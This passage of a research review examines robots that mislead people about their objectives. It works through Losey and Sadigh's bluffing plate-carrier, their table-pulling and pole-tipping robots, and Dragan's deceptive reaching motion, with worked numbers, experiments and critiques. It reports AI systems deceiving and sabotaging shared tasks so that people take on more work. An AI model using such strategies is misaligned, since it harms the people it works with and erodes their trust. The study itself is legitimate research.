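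∂J/∂x_victim + δ × ∂J/∂x_deceiver = 0

and the deceiver controls δ by choosing how strongly to copy the wobble.

In the main example, two companies set prices, and the deceiver makes its rival underestimate how many sales the rival would lose by raising its price. With the example's numbers, the rival's price rises from about 43 to 58. The deceiver's profit rises from about 222 to 1,000, and the rival's falls from about 889 to 828.

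If the deceiver had instead led openly in the same market, committing publicly to its best price of 40, the rival would have answered with 45. By the same formulas, the deceiver would have earned 250 and the rival 1,125. Leading would have helped both companies, but would have earned the deceiver only a quarter of what lying did. The deceived rival also fails the best-response test, because its best answer to the deceiver's actual price is about 47.

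The trick has no effect if the victim's two slopes are zero at exactly the same combinations of actions, because adding a multiple of one to the other then changes nothing. With two players and quadratic costs, this happens when the victim's cost depends only on a weighted sum of the two actions. In the load-sharing game, the person also dislikes their own effort, so one slope is zero where u_r + 2u_h = 1 and the other where u_r + u_h = 1. If θ_h were 0, the two lines would be the same and the trick wouldn't work on the person. For the two companies, Tang and colleagues found no market parameters that make the trick ineffective.

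A player that is immune to the copied wobble can still be misled by a false objective. In one of the immune games that Tang and colleagues construct, the protected player's best action is −(7 + x_2)/3, where x_2 is the other player's action, so it would choose differently if it wrongly expected a different x_2. But in that game it can reach its lowest possible cost whatever x_2 is, provided it responds to the real value. A false objective therefore can't hurt it if the other player acts as that objective implies, but can if the other player drops the pretence and acts differently.

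### Choosing the objective for real

A designer who wants the benefits of θ̃ = 2 could also build a robot that really has θ_r = 2 and tell people so, which leaves nobody with a false belief. The designer's own interests might still correspond to θ = 1. The robot then pushes 0.2 because that is its best response, the person pushes 0.4, and the designer gets −0.20, the same as the open leader.

Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions or incentives rule out a concession. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) applies the idea to firms whose owners publicly set their managers' pay before the managers compete. If the firms compete on quantity, an owner who cares only about profit should pay the manager partly for sales. The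 manager will then produce more than a profit-maximizer would, and the rival, knowing this, will produce less. If the firms compete on price, the owner should instead penalize sales, so that the manager keeps prices high and the rival keeps its prices high too.

This works only if the rival knows the contract and believes it is real. An owner who published one contract and secretly gave the manager another would be like an optimistic robot, presenting a false objective that it is free to drop.

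### Following without a false belief

Roboticists had already built planners that treat people as followers. The best-known early example is a driving planner that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016 in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Sadigh later co-wrote the plate-carrying paper. Planners that treat other drivers as moving obstacles tend to be overly cautious. Sadigh's planner modelled the other driver as someone with a reward function who would respond as well as possible to the car's next few moves. It chose those moves for the response they would produce. For example, it might merge ahead of a driver because it predicted that they would slow down.

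That driver slows down because there is a car in front of them, and would do so whatever they believed about the car's objective. Slowing down is also the best response to what the car did. But the car replans at every step, so it is committed only to its current move, and a driver who relied on the rest of the plan could be surprised if the plan changed.

A robot that leads openly doesn't need the person to believe anything about θ_r, but it does need to know θ_h. Suppose the person in the load-sharing game has a θ_h of 3 and the robot thinks it is 1. The robot pushes 0.2 and expects the person to push 0.4, but the person pushes only 0.2, and the robot's reward is −0.40. If the robot had known θ_h, it would have pushed 0.36 and received −0.36.

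A leader can learn what a follower values by making offers. Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, study a leader that can give the follower part of its own payoff in return for a different response. In their example, the leader prefers apples and the follower bananas, so both can gain from a trade. The leader doesn't know how the follower weighs one good against the other, but each acceptance or refusal rules out some of the possible weights. One of their rules for choosing offers considers how useful an answer would be in later rounds, so it takes more risks early on. They call this manipulation, although the follower sees the offer, receives what was promised and is free to refuse. If payoffs were transferable in the big-job game, a robot that openly coasted could give the person 1 point to start the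 job anyway, and each would end up with 1.

A robot can also arrange the task so that the person's next move reveals their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls the moments at which people with different goals would act differently "critical decision points", and its planner searches for them. The planner looks several moves ahead and scores each possible future on whether the robot's actions would be useful for many of the goals the person might have, and on how much the person's behaviour would reveal about their actual goal. When cooking, the robot fetches things that many recipes need, such as a spoon. This leaves the person with the steps that only some recipes share, and when they reach for the sugar instead of the salt, the robot can tell that they are making a parfait and not oatmeal.

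In simulation, with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 7.02 for a planner that chose each move to learn as much as possible and 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without steering the person. However, the simulated cooks followed set recipes, and one of the researchers played the human partner in the two trials with a physical robot.

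The robot needs a list of possible goals in advance, and it assumes that the person sticks to one of them. Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in hide-and-seek, with the robot as seeker. The robot caught the hider sooner with this method than when it searched at random or moved closer whenever the hider was in view. Unlike a cook, a hider has a reason to mislead the robot. A hider who understood what the robot was doing could act at each decision point as if heading somewhere else, much as the poacher posed as a different type.

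## Can a robot's actions teach a false objective?

An optimistic robot assumes that the person will believe whatever it wants them to. Without that assumption, the robot has to create the belief through its actions, and misleading actions work against its real objective. To pretend that carrying is hard, a robot in the plate game leaves plates in the kitchen that it would prefer to have on the table. Whether the pretence is worthwhile depends on how far each action shifts the person's belief.

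Losey and Sadigh work this out for the trusting human, who learns from the robot's actions but assumes that the robot is conservative. Write b for the person's belief and p_r^N(θ), as before, for the plan of a conservative robot with objective θ. The two conditions are now

p_h gives the highest average of R_h(p_r^N(θ), p_h; θ_h), with θ drawn from b, and

p_r gives the highest R_r(p_r, p_h; θ_r), given that the person follows this p_h.

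This version replaces the optimistic robot's single taught objective, θ̃, with the person's whole belief, b, about θ. The person imagines a conservative robot for each possible θ, weights it by how likely they think that θ is, and picks the plan that does best on average. The robot can't simply choose b, because the belief starts from what the person knew beforehand and changes only when they see the robot act.

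### From a game to a planning problem

Games are hard to solve because each player's best plan depends on the other's. But the trusting human's plan doesn't depend on the real robot's. They imagine a robot that doesn't take their beliefs into account, so anyone who knows those beliefs can predict what they will do. The real robot can therefore treat the person as part of the environment when it plans.

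This leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent whose actions move a state from one step to the next. Losey and Sadigh enlarge the state so that it includes the person's mind:

s = (x, θ_h, b)

Each step then has three parts.

1. **Prediction.** The robot solves the game for every possible θ as if both players knew it. It weights the resulting plans by b and finds the person's best response, u_h.
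2. **Action.** The robot picks u_r. The two act at the same moment, so u_r cannot change u_h in this step.
3. **Transition.** The world moves to its next state, x′ = f(x, u_r, u_h). θ_h stays the same. The person sees u_r and updates b to b′, by Bayes' rule or whatever other learning rule the robot thinks they use.

The robot chooses its actions by looking ahead. If V is the most reward it can still collect, then

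V(x, b) = the highest value, over all u_r, of [reward now + V(x′, b′)]

The robot's action u_r affects both the next state x′ and the person's next belief b′, so the robot may accept a worse state to get a more useful belief. It never does this in the last step, because there are no later human actions to influence.

Losey and Sadigh call the interaction "underactuated", a term roboticists use for machines with fewer motors than ways of moving. The usual example is a cart with a pole hinged on top, where the motor pushes only the cart and the controller has to get the pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Similarly, a robot cannot directly control a person's hands, but it can change the physical situation the person responds to or the person's belief. In the plate game, only changing the belief is useful, because each extra plate is worth one point however many are already on the table.

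### Finishing the plate game

A conservative robot brings two plates at a time if its θ is below 1/3, one if θ is between 1/3 and 1, and none if θ is above 1. The trusting human uses these thresholds as likelihoods. Losey and Sadigh first give the human a uniform prior, in which all values from 0 to 1.5 are equally likely. When the robot brings one plate, the human rules out every value below 1/3 or above 1, which leaves a uniform belief from 1/3 to 1 with a mean of 2/3. The human now considers the robot's real θ_r, 0.2, impossible.

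In the second step, the person brings two plates and the robot stays idle. Three plates end up on the table, so the robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person gets 3 − 1 = 2.

To see when this pays, compare the robot's possible first moves:

- If it brings two plates, the person concludes that it carries easily and leaves the next trip to it as well. The robot's total is 4 − 8θ_r.
- If it brings one, the person takes over. The total is 3 − θ_r.
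- If it brings none, the person takes over and the table has one plate fewer. The total is 2.

Bringing one plate beats bringing two when 3 − θ_r > 4 − 8θ_r, or θ_r > 1/7, and beats bringing none when θ_r < 1. A robot with a θ_r of 0.1 gets 3.2 points for bringing two plates and 2.9 for misleading the person by bringing one, so it brings two. Between 1/7 and 1/3, the robot could efficiently bring two plates but brings one to mislead the person. Above 1/3, a conservative robot would bring one plate anyway, and the person's conclusion is correct.

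The bluff lowers the pair's total score from 6.4 points to 4.8. The robot's score rises by 0.4, from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls by 2, from 4 to 2. Each loses a point because the table is a plate short, and most of the penalty for carrying moves from the robot to the person.

The result also assumes that both players expect the same equilibrium. If the person gets up, they earn 2 points for two plates and lose 1, for a net gain of 1. They would gain the same amount by staying put if the robot brought one more plate, so the belief alone doesn't force them to get up. If they stayed put while the robot sat idle as planned, the robot would end with only 0.8.

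### A person who suspects

The rational human drops the trusting human's assumption. In their half of the conditions, the conservative plan p_r^N(θ) gives way to p_r^B(θ), the plan a robot with objective θ would follow if it took the person's beliefs into account:

p_h gives the highest average of R_h(p_r^B(θ), p_h; θ_h), with θ drawn from b.

The robot's plan and the person's interpretation of it depend on each other, so the problem is again a game. Game theorists call its solution a Bayesian equilibrium.

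This person knows that every robot with θ between 1/7 and 1 brings a single plate. After seeing a robot do this, they spread their belief evenly over that range, with a mean of 4/7 instead of 2/3. Although they allow for a bluff, they still carry two plates and end with 2 points, like the trusting human.

The rational human's suspicion doesn't help, because they learn nothing from the single plate about whether the robot is a good carrier. The bluffing range, from 1/7 to 1/3, makes up 2/9 of the range from 1/7 to 1, so they put the chance of a bluff at 2/9. But before the robot did anything, the chance that its θ was below 1/3 was also 2/9, since 1/3 is 2/9 of 1.5. They take over because they already thought the robot probably wasn't a good carrier.

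Suspicion does help when the person starts out closer to the truth. Losey and Sadigh also tried a Boltzmann prior, which here gives most of the probability to low values of θ. After seeing one plate, the trusting human still rules out every value below 1/3, however likely it seemed before, and ends with a mean estimate of 0.43. The rational human is much harder to convince. Suppose the prior falls off exponentially with a scale of 0.1, which reproduces the trusting human's estimate, and every robot with θ between 1/7 and 1 tries bringing one plate. A rational human who saw one plate would then be about 85 percent sure that the robot could easily have brought two. One plate is not enough to make them get up, so the robot brings all four.

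| Person | Prior | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows θ_r | None needed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Trusting | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Rational | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Trusting | Boltzmann | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.8 |
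| Rational | Boltzmann | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |

Real people probably fall somewhere between the two models. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated cases in between, using a buyer and a seller, in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer buys one. A naive seller who sees the buyer walk eight steps for an apple infers that apples are worth at least eight to the buyer, and charges just under that.

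A buyer who foresees that the seller will set prices based on his choice will take a nearby apple even if he prefers oranges, so that she prices oranges lower. A seller who foresees that trick ignores the choice of a nearby fruit, since the buyer would take it whichever he preferred, but she still learns from a long walk to a fruit. A buyer who anticipates this suspicious seller can barely deceive her. He still keeps bluffing much as she expects, because if he chose honestly, she would read too much into his choice and overcharge him for his favourite.

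The trusting human corresponds to the naive seller, and the robot that exploits this trust corresponds to the first scheming buyer. The rational human reasons more deeply than any of these sellers, because a Bayesian equilibrium sets no limit on the levels of reasoning. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, but they tested only simulated agents and leave open how closely people would match them.

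### Two rounds of load sharing

In the plate game, the robot can tell only large lies because it must bring zero, one or two plates. In the load-sharing game, it can choose any amount of effort, so it can mislead by small amounts. Each player loses the square of the shortfall plus θ times the square of their own effort. When θ is 1 for both, two honest players each exert an effort of 1/3 and lose 0.222 per round.

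Let them play two rounds, and let the person start with the correct estimate, θ_r = 1. After the first round, they adopt whichever value would explain the push they saw. A conservative robot pushes 1/(1 + 2θ), so if the real one pushes a, the new estimate is

θ̂ = (1/a − 1)/2

In the second round, the person expects another push of a and supplies (1 − a)/2. The robot's best response is (1 + a)/4. Its total over both rounds is therefore

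−(2/3 − a)² − a² − (1 + a)²/8

This is highest at a = 13/51, or about 0.255. By pushing 0.255 instead of 0.333, the robot raises the person's estimate of θ_r from 1 to about 1.46. It loses about 0.012 in the first round from the extra shortfall and gains about 0.025 in the second, when the person pushes harder.

| Robot | Robot's pushes | Person's pushes | Estimate after round one | Robot's total | Person's total |
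|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | −0.444 | −0.444 |
| Plans for a trusting human | 0.255, 0.314 | 0.333, 0.373 | 1.46 | −0.431 | −0.518 |
| Optimistic | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.333, 0.375 | 1.5 | −0.439 | −0.566 |

The person began with the right answer and would have kept it if the robot had behaved naturally. The robot gains 0.013 by behaving differently, but the person loses 0.073.

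The optimistic robot assumes that the person will push 0.5 in both rounds, because they already believe the robot will hardly push. It therefore pushes 0.25 twice, expecting a total of −0.25, but gets −0.439. Part of the shortfall comes from the first round, in which the person holds the correct belief. But the robot would have fallen short even with a person who started out completely fooled. A push of 0.25 is too large for a robot that heavily penalizes effort and fits a θ of 1.5, so it would partly correct the person's false belief. The person would then cut their own push from 0.5 to 0.375, and the robot would end with −0.328.

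It could avoid this by not pushing at all in the first round. That would teach the extreme objective perfectly, but its total would be −0.569, much worse than with honesty. The planner chooses a modest lie because a larger one would lose more than it gained.

Even the modest lie is risky. If the person ignores the first push and keeps their estimate at 1, the robot that planned on teaching them gets −0.458. Compared with being honest, it loses exactly as much as it would have gained had the person learned, so the plan is worthwhile only if the person is more likely than not to learn as expected.

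The person might also be suspicious and assume that any robot will reduce its first push in the way just calculated. They then correctly read a push of 0.255 as coming from a robot with θ_r = 1. But if the robot is honest and pushes 1/3, they conclude that its θ_r is about 0.62, since only a robot that minded effort so little would push that hard while trying to look weak. They expect it to push about 0.41 next time and supply only 0.29 themselves. The honest robot pushes 1/3 again, the load falls short, and both do slightly worse in that round than if the person had trusted the robot.

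*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes the same drawback in simulated agents. Overly cautious agents came to believe that a guileless partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. Assuming that every robot is deceptive is therefore a poor defence if most robots are honest.

### Teaching the true objective

Other roboticists have used much the same methods to make robots easier to understand, and their experiments are the best evidence of how much people learn about an objective from watching a robot. In their 2017 work with a self-driving car, Huang and colleagues chose which situations to show people but did not change how the car drove.

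That restriction limits what the viewer can wrongly conclude. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, define a demonstration's behaviour equivalence class as the set of reward functions for which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Their delivery robot takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud, which shows that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. When avoiding the mud would take a four-step detour, the robot drives straight through, which shows that the penalty is no larger than that for four steps. The true penalty, equal to three steps, lies between these limits.

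When a robot demonstrates optimal behaviour, the viewer may remain uncertain about its objective but never rules out the true one. A bluffing robot can make the viewer rule it out. In the plate-carrying example, a human who trusts the robot and sees it carry a single plate concludes that its objective lies between 1/3 and 1, but the true value is 0.2.

A viewer who made exact inferences would need just one of Huang and colleagues' examples to identify the car's objective, but people don't reason this exactly. With real viewers, even the most effective examples, chosen for someone who can't tell similar-looking trajectories apart, did not significantly outperform a random selection until the researchers made sure that they covered every kind of manoeuvre. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think that it always merged in front, and they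 predicted its merging less well than people who had seen neither. A robot could therefore mislead people through honest behaviour, just by controlling which situations they see.

Attempts to teach objectives in this way have also failed. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* reports that an earlier method, which built up from simple demonstrations to harder ones, produced no significant learning gains. The remedy was to choose demonstrations that contrasted with what the learner would have expected the robot to do. Lee and colleagues added tests in which the robot asks the person to predict its path, corrects mistakes, and updates its model of what the person believes. This cut the regret in people's answers (the reward their predicted paths would have lost) by 43 percent compared with a baseline. A robot that misleads someone during a shared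 task usually has no such test, and must guess from the person's behaviour whether the lesson worked.

The robot also has to estimate how the person learns. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot arm that reaches for a plate and tries to show an onlooker that it isn't reaching for the cup. Some onlookers learn most from a direct reach and others from an exaggerated one. A robot that wasn't told the onlooker's type did best by exaggerating a little, then adapting. After about five reaches, it taught as well as a robot that had been told from the start. However, the simulated robot could observe the onlooker's exact belief after every reach.

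Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modelled how people learn by fitting a neural network to data from 12 people instead of assuming a learning rule. They put the person's changing estimate of how a robot arm moves, rather than of its objective, into the state of the robot's planning problem, as Losey and Sadigh did with the belief. Ten other people steered the arm by hand gestures while it drifted to one side, and the robot could alter their commands to help them learn about the drift. With this help, they steered closer to the ideal than when they practised alone.

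At first, the robot exaggerated the drift, misrepresenting how the arm would normally respond so that people would understand the arm sooner. The plate-carrier also misrepresents itself, but it does so to keep people from understanding its strength. Nothing built into this kind of planner favors accurate beliefs. Tian and colleagues' robot taught people the true value because its reward penalized the gap between that value and their estimate.

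The simulations also included a learner who ignores small surprises. The robot had to keep correcting this learner, because the last part of the error never produced a surprise large enough to notice. A person like that might not notice a push of 0.255 when they expected 0.333, in which case the load-sharing robot's subtle lie would fail.

All of this planning depends on people treating behaviour as evidence of an objective, which they do to different degrees. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) sorted participants by how they reasoned about two simulated robots. Those who reasoned roughly by inverse reinforcement learning, as these models assume, predicted the robots best, but others learned in different ways. Narayan also showed people demonstrations that were openly false and asked them to correct the mistakes. Correcting the mistakes and explaining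 their reasoning aloud together helped them remember the robots' real behaviour over time.

For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had watched robots learn a task. Their explanations covered what the robot knew, how it made decisions and how it learned, as well as its goals. Someone who explains the single plate by what the robot knows may decide that the robot misheard the request for two, and send it back to the kitchen.

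## What happened when misleading robots were tried in simulation and with people?

Losey and Sadigh tested their planners on simulated people, then tested a much simpler strategy on ten real people. In the simulation, a person and a robot push a table to a goal. The task resembles the load-sharing game, but involves many small pushes.

### Pushing a table

The table slides along a line. It starts at rest, one unit from the goal, and the pair have ten seconds, divided into half-second steps. With p for position, v for velocity, m for the table's mass, c for friction and Δ for the length of a step:

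new p = p + Δ × v

new v = (1 − cΔ/m) × v + (Δ/m) × (u_r + u_h)

These dynamics are linear, and the costs are quadratic:

robot's cost = (final p)² + (final v)² + θ_r × Δ × (sum of u_r²)

person's cost = (final p)² + (final v)² + θ_h × Δ × (sum of u_h²)

Both players receive the same penalty if the table does not end up at rest at the goal, and each receives a further penalty for their own effort. The game has only one equilibrium, so the players can't disagree about which equilibrium to follow.

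In each run, Losey and Sadigh drew θ_r from values around 5 and θ_h from values around 1. The person's first estimate of θ_r lay between 0.05 and 0.15, so they believed the robot gave almost no weight to saving effort, when it actually gave this more weight than they did. After each step, the person corrected the estimate by a rule much like the one in Li and colleagues' planner. The simulation used five learning rates, from 0 (no learning) to 20.

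Three robots took part: a conservative one, an optimistic one, and a trust-aware one that planned for a trusting human. The conservative and optimistic robots only pushed the table toward the goal, while the trust-aware robot began by pulling it away.

Pulling wastes effort and leaves the table further from the goal, so it makes sense only as a way to change the person's mind. Only the trust-aware robot has a reason to pull, because the other two don't model how the person learns. The person expects the robot to push in proportion to the distance left. As the table moves backward, they expect a harder push, but the robot pulls instead, so they conclude that it dislikes effort and take over.

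The trust-aware robot exerted more total effort than the other two, but its overall cost was lower at every learning rate tested. The person's cost was also lower. The faster the person learned, the smaller the share of the robot's effort that went into pulling.

Some arithmetic with these equations shows why both could gain. Take θ_r = 5, θ_h = 1 and a first estimate of 0.1. A person who knew θ_r would push at least five times as hard as the robot at every step. A person who believes the estimate expects the robot to push at least ten times as hard as they do, so they wait for it. The conservative robot thinks they know better and waits for them. If the person never learned, these would be the results with a conservative robot:

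| | Distance left at the end | Robot's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows θ_r | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Person keeps the estimate of 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A person who learns falls somewhere in between, because even a conservative robot's weak pushes gradually raise the person's estimate. The pull raises it sooner, which benefits both the person and the robot because both are penalized for the remaining distance.

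### Was the person misled?

Losey and Sadigh say that the pull best misled the person because it produced the largest of the three estimates of θ_r, but that doesn't show the estimate was too high. The first estimate was far too low, so raising it from 0.1 toward 5 corrects a mistake and misleads the person about θ_r only if the estimate goes past the true value.

The learning rule would allow the person's estimate of θ to rise past the true value. A person who watches a conservative robot stops adjusting their estimate once it is right, because the robot's pushes then match what they expect. But no positive θ would lead a conservative robot to pull the table backward. While the pull lasts, no estimate fits what the person sees, so the estimate keeps rising.

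The robot had little to gain from going that far, though. Its cost is only 0.013 when the person knows the truth, so a false belief could reduce it by no more than that. An overshoot would not hurt the person much either. Someone who decided that the robot would never push could move the table alone at a cost of 0.095, slightly more than the 0.084 they incur when they know the truth but far less than 0.56. So the savings in this simulation come almost entirely from undoing a mistake that the person started with. In the plate game, by contrast, the robot gained by leaving the person worse off.

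Losey and Sadigh chose the low first estimate to study people who underestimate how much the robot's objective penalizes effort. Someone who overestimated this penalty would already be doing too much of the pushing, and the robot would have to work harder if it corrected them.

### People who don't learn

The pull helps only if the person learns from it. Losey and Sadigh also paired the trust-aware robot with two kinds of simulated people who don't learn about θ_r, while the robot still assumed a learning rate of 5, 10 or 20. One kind kept their first estimate throughout, and the other expected the robot's next few actions to repeat its latest one.

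With these partners, the trust-aware robot could do worse than both the conservative and the optimistic robot. The person with a fixed estimate doesn't learn from the pull, so it only leaves the table further away. The person who extrapolates may push harder while the robot is pulling, but stops expecting the pull to continue as soon as the robot changes direction.

The damage was smaller when the robot assumed a higher learning rate. A robot that expects its partner to learn quickly uses only a small pull, so it has less to correct if the lesson fails. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot start by assuming a fast learner when it is unsure whether the person trusts it. Such a robot would presumably stop teaching a slow learner too soon.

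### Ten people and a pendulum

In their study with people, Losey and Sadigh used a computer version of the cart with a pole hinged on top. Ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 moved the cart with a keyboard while a virtual robot also pushed it. Whenever the person stopped, the robot had to keep the pole up by itself. After practising without the robot, each person did five trials with a conservative robot, which always pushed to straighten the pole, and five with a robot that began by tipping it further over. Half the volunteers used the tipping robot first.

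With the tipping robot, the pole stayed upright for less of the time, and people spent more of the time at the controls. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated statements about each robot on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average agreement that | Conservative robot | Tipping robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| they understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
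| the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | below 0.01 |
| they adapted to the robot over time | 3.75 | 5.1 | below 0.01 |

Participants felt they understood the two robots about equally well, but they were much less inclined to think the tipping robot's goal was to have the pole upright. That was its goal, so Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot had misled the participants.

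But the robot's reward had two parts, one for an upright pole and one for getting the person to do the balancing, so its objective did differ from the participant's. The shared-goals score combines responses to two statements: that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright and, reverse-scored, that its objective differed from the participant's. Some of the drop from 5.60 to 3.45 may therefore come from people who correctly noticed this difference.

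The extra effort may also have had little to do with people's beliefs about the robot. A falling pole needs more correction no matter who tipped it, and a person might grab the controls without thinking about the robot at all. The study had no trials in which a simulated gust of wind tipped the pole by the same amount, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The survey's reported p-values are also probably too low. The tests have 19 degrees of freedom, which is what 20 pairs of answers would give, but only 10 people took part. Losey and Sadigh seem to have treated each person's two answers on a topic as independent, although one person's answers to related questions tend to agree.

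The tipping robot followed a fixed rule that Losey and Sadigh describe as inspired by the trusting model. It did not plan its pushes or predict what the person would conclude from them. The study therefore tests whether sabotage gets people involved, but not whether the planner can choose the right amount of sabotage. No participant worked with an optimistic robot, so the results for that robot come only from worked examples and simulated people.

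### Robots told to deceive

There is stronger evidence that movement alone can plant a false belief, and it comes from robots that had explicit instructions to do so. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, presented such a robot in 2014, and described seven studies of it a year later in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). Their robot reaches for one of several objects and tries to hide which. It models an observer who expects efficient movement:

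P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now))

Here V_G is the minimum cost of a path to goal G from a given position. The observer in effect judges each goal by how much closer the robot has come to it. Suppose two bottles are equally likely targets and V_G is 5 for each. The robot moves its arm to a point where V_G is 3 for the left-hand bottle and still 5 for the right-hand one. The odds are then e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the left-hand bottle. A robot whose real target is the right-hand bottle chooses the path that keeps that bottle's probability as low as possible for as long as possible.

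In most of the studies by Dragan and colleagues, the observer's only task was to guess, so the results show what people believed but not how those beliefs affected their actions.

Six people and a professional animator first drew deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In about two-thirds of cases, they exaggerated a movement toward the wrong target. In other cases, they switched back and forth between targets or kept the target ambiguous until the end. The model could generate versions of all three strategies.

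Online participants then watched videos of the moving disc that stopped partway, and guessed where it was going. In a test with 234 people, the deceptive paths fooled significantly more people than a straight path did. The model's exaggerated path did almost as well as the animator's, but by the last of the three stopping points, 65 percent of viewers had guessed its real target. A path drawn by one of the amateurs, which hovered around the wrong target first, fooled people for longer.

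A study of another 313 people compared the three strategies and found that exaggeration misled them most. Many of those who saw the ambiguous path were unsure where the disc was heading, as intended, but a surprising number were very confident that it was heading for one side, even though it was moving straight up the middle.

The method also worked with a real robot arm, in a test with 120 people. Those who were deceived reasoned much as the model predicts, commenting that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm finally turned toward its real target, some dismissed the turn as, for example, an adjustment of the hand.

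In one study, 12 people played against the robot face to face, trying to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. The robot moved honestly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, seven players thought it had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch.

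Those three players reacted much as a trusting human would. But after a single deceptive round, most of the players suspected that the misleading movement was intentional. They were in a contest, where people expect tricks, and the researchers had asked them whether it was intentional, which may have suggested the idea. Someone setting a table has less reason to suspect deception.

The players rated the robot a better opponent after the deception, but they trusted it less. One player still trusted it because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had kept to the rules, but said they now knew it could trick them.

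### Limits and later experiments

A deceptive path works only on someone who expects efficient movement. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) added a parameter to a similar model for how much efficiency the observer expects. When the observer expects little, a detour is weak evidence of the robot's goal. Making the observer ten times more tolerant of waste has the same effect as dividing every cost by ten, which cuts the odds in the bottle example from 7.4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. An observer who expects no efficiency considers every goal equally likely whatever the robot does, so the best deceptive plan is to go straight to the real goal.

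*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends these planners to false goals that move. To keep its goal ambiguous, an agent follows the shifting line halfway between the false goal and the real one before committing. The demonstrations are simulations, so they don't test whether a human observer would be fooled.

In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, in-person experiment. They based it on ice cream vendors who hold out a cone and whisk it away several times before handing it over. Their robot arm held a model cone on the end of a 55-centimetre rod and tracked the person's hand. In one of its five tricks, it moved the cone around a circle, which tempted people to chase the cone when reaching straight across would have worked better.

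Kim and colleagues recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment fault. Participants knew that a robot would hand them something, but not that it would tease them. Each received the cone once directly and once after the tricks, in random order.

Participants rated the teasing robot as more deceptive than the direct one. They also found it more enjoyable and engaging, but trusted it less and felt less safe. The tricks misled people about where the cone would go next, not about the robot's ultimate goal, and the robot always handed the cone over in the end.

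The loss of trust matches what happened in the bottle game and is a wider concern in the field. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2024), a systematic review of human-robot interaction (HRI), calls for careful design to limit deception's harm to trust while keeping its benefits. In the ice cream study, the tricks also led people to rate the robot as more competent and themselves as less competent.

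## How long does the influence last once people adapt?

A robot that misleads someone may gain less each time it does so, because the person sees what it actually does. The load-sharing game shows how fast the gain can shrink. Suppose θ is 1 for both players and they play many rounds. The person starts out certain that the robot will not push, so they push 0.5. In every later round, the person expects the robot to repeat its last push, and the robot best-responds to the person's push.

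| Round | Person's push | Robot's push | Robot's gain over honest play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.002 |

By the fourth round, the pair are almost back at the honest outcome, in which each pushes 1/3. The false belief fades because the robot keeps pushing harder than the belief predicts. The robot could maintain the belief by acting as it predicts, but then it would gain at most what an open leader would, which here is 0.022 a round. To gain more, it has to surprise the person, who then knows more in the next round.

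Even the small, steady gain depends on the person answering the same push in the same way every time.

### Drivers who stop yielding

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a simulated self-driving car. The car planned as a leader, treated each meeting with a driver as a new game, and tried to slow the driver down as much as it could without crashing. The drivers earned points for getting ahead, so they had a reason to resist.

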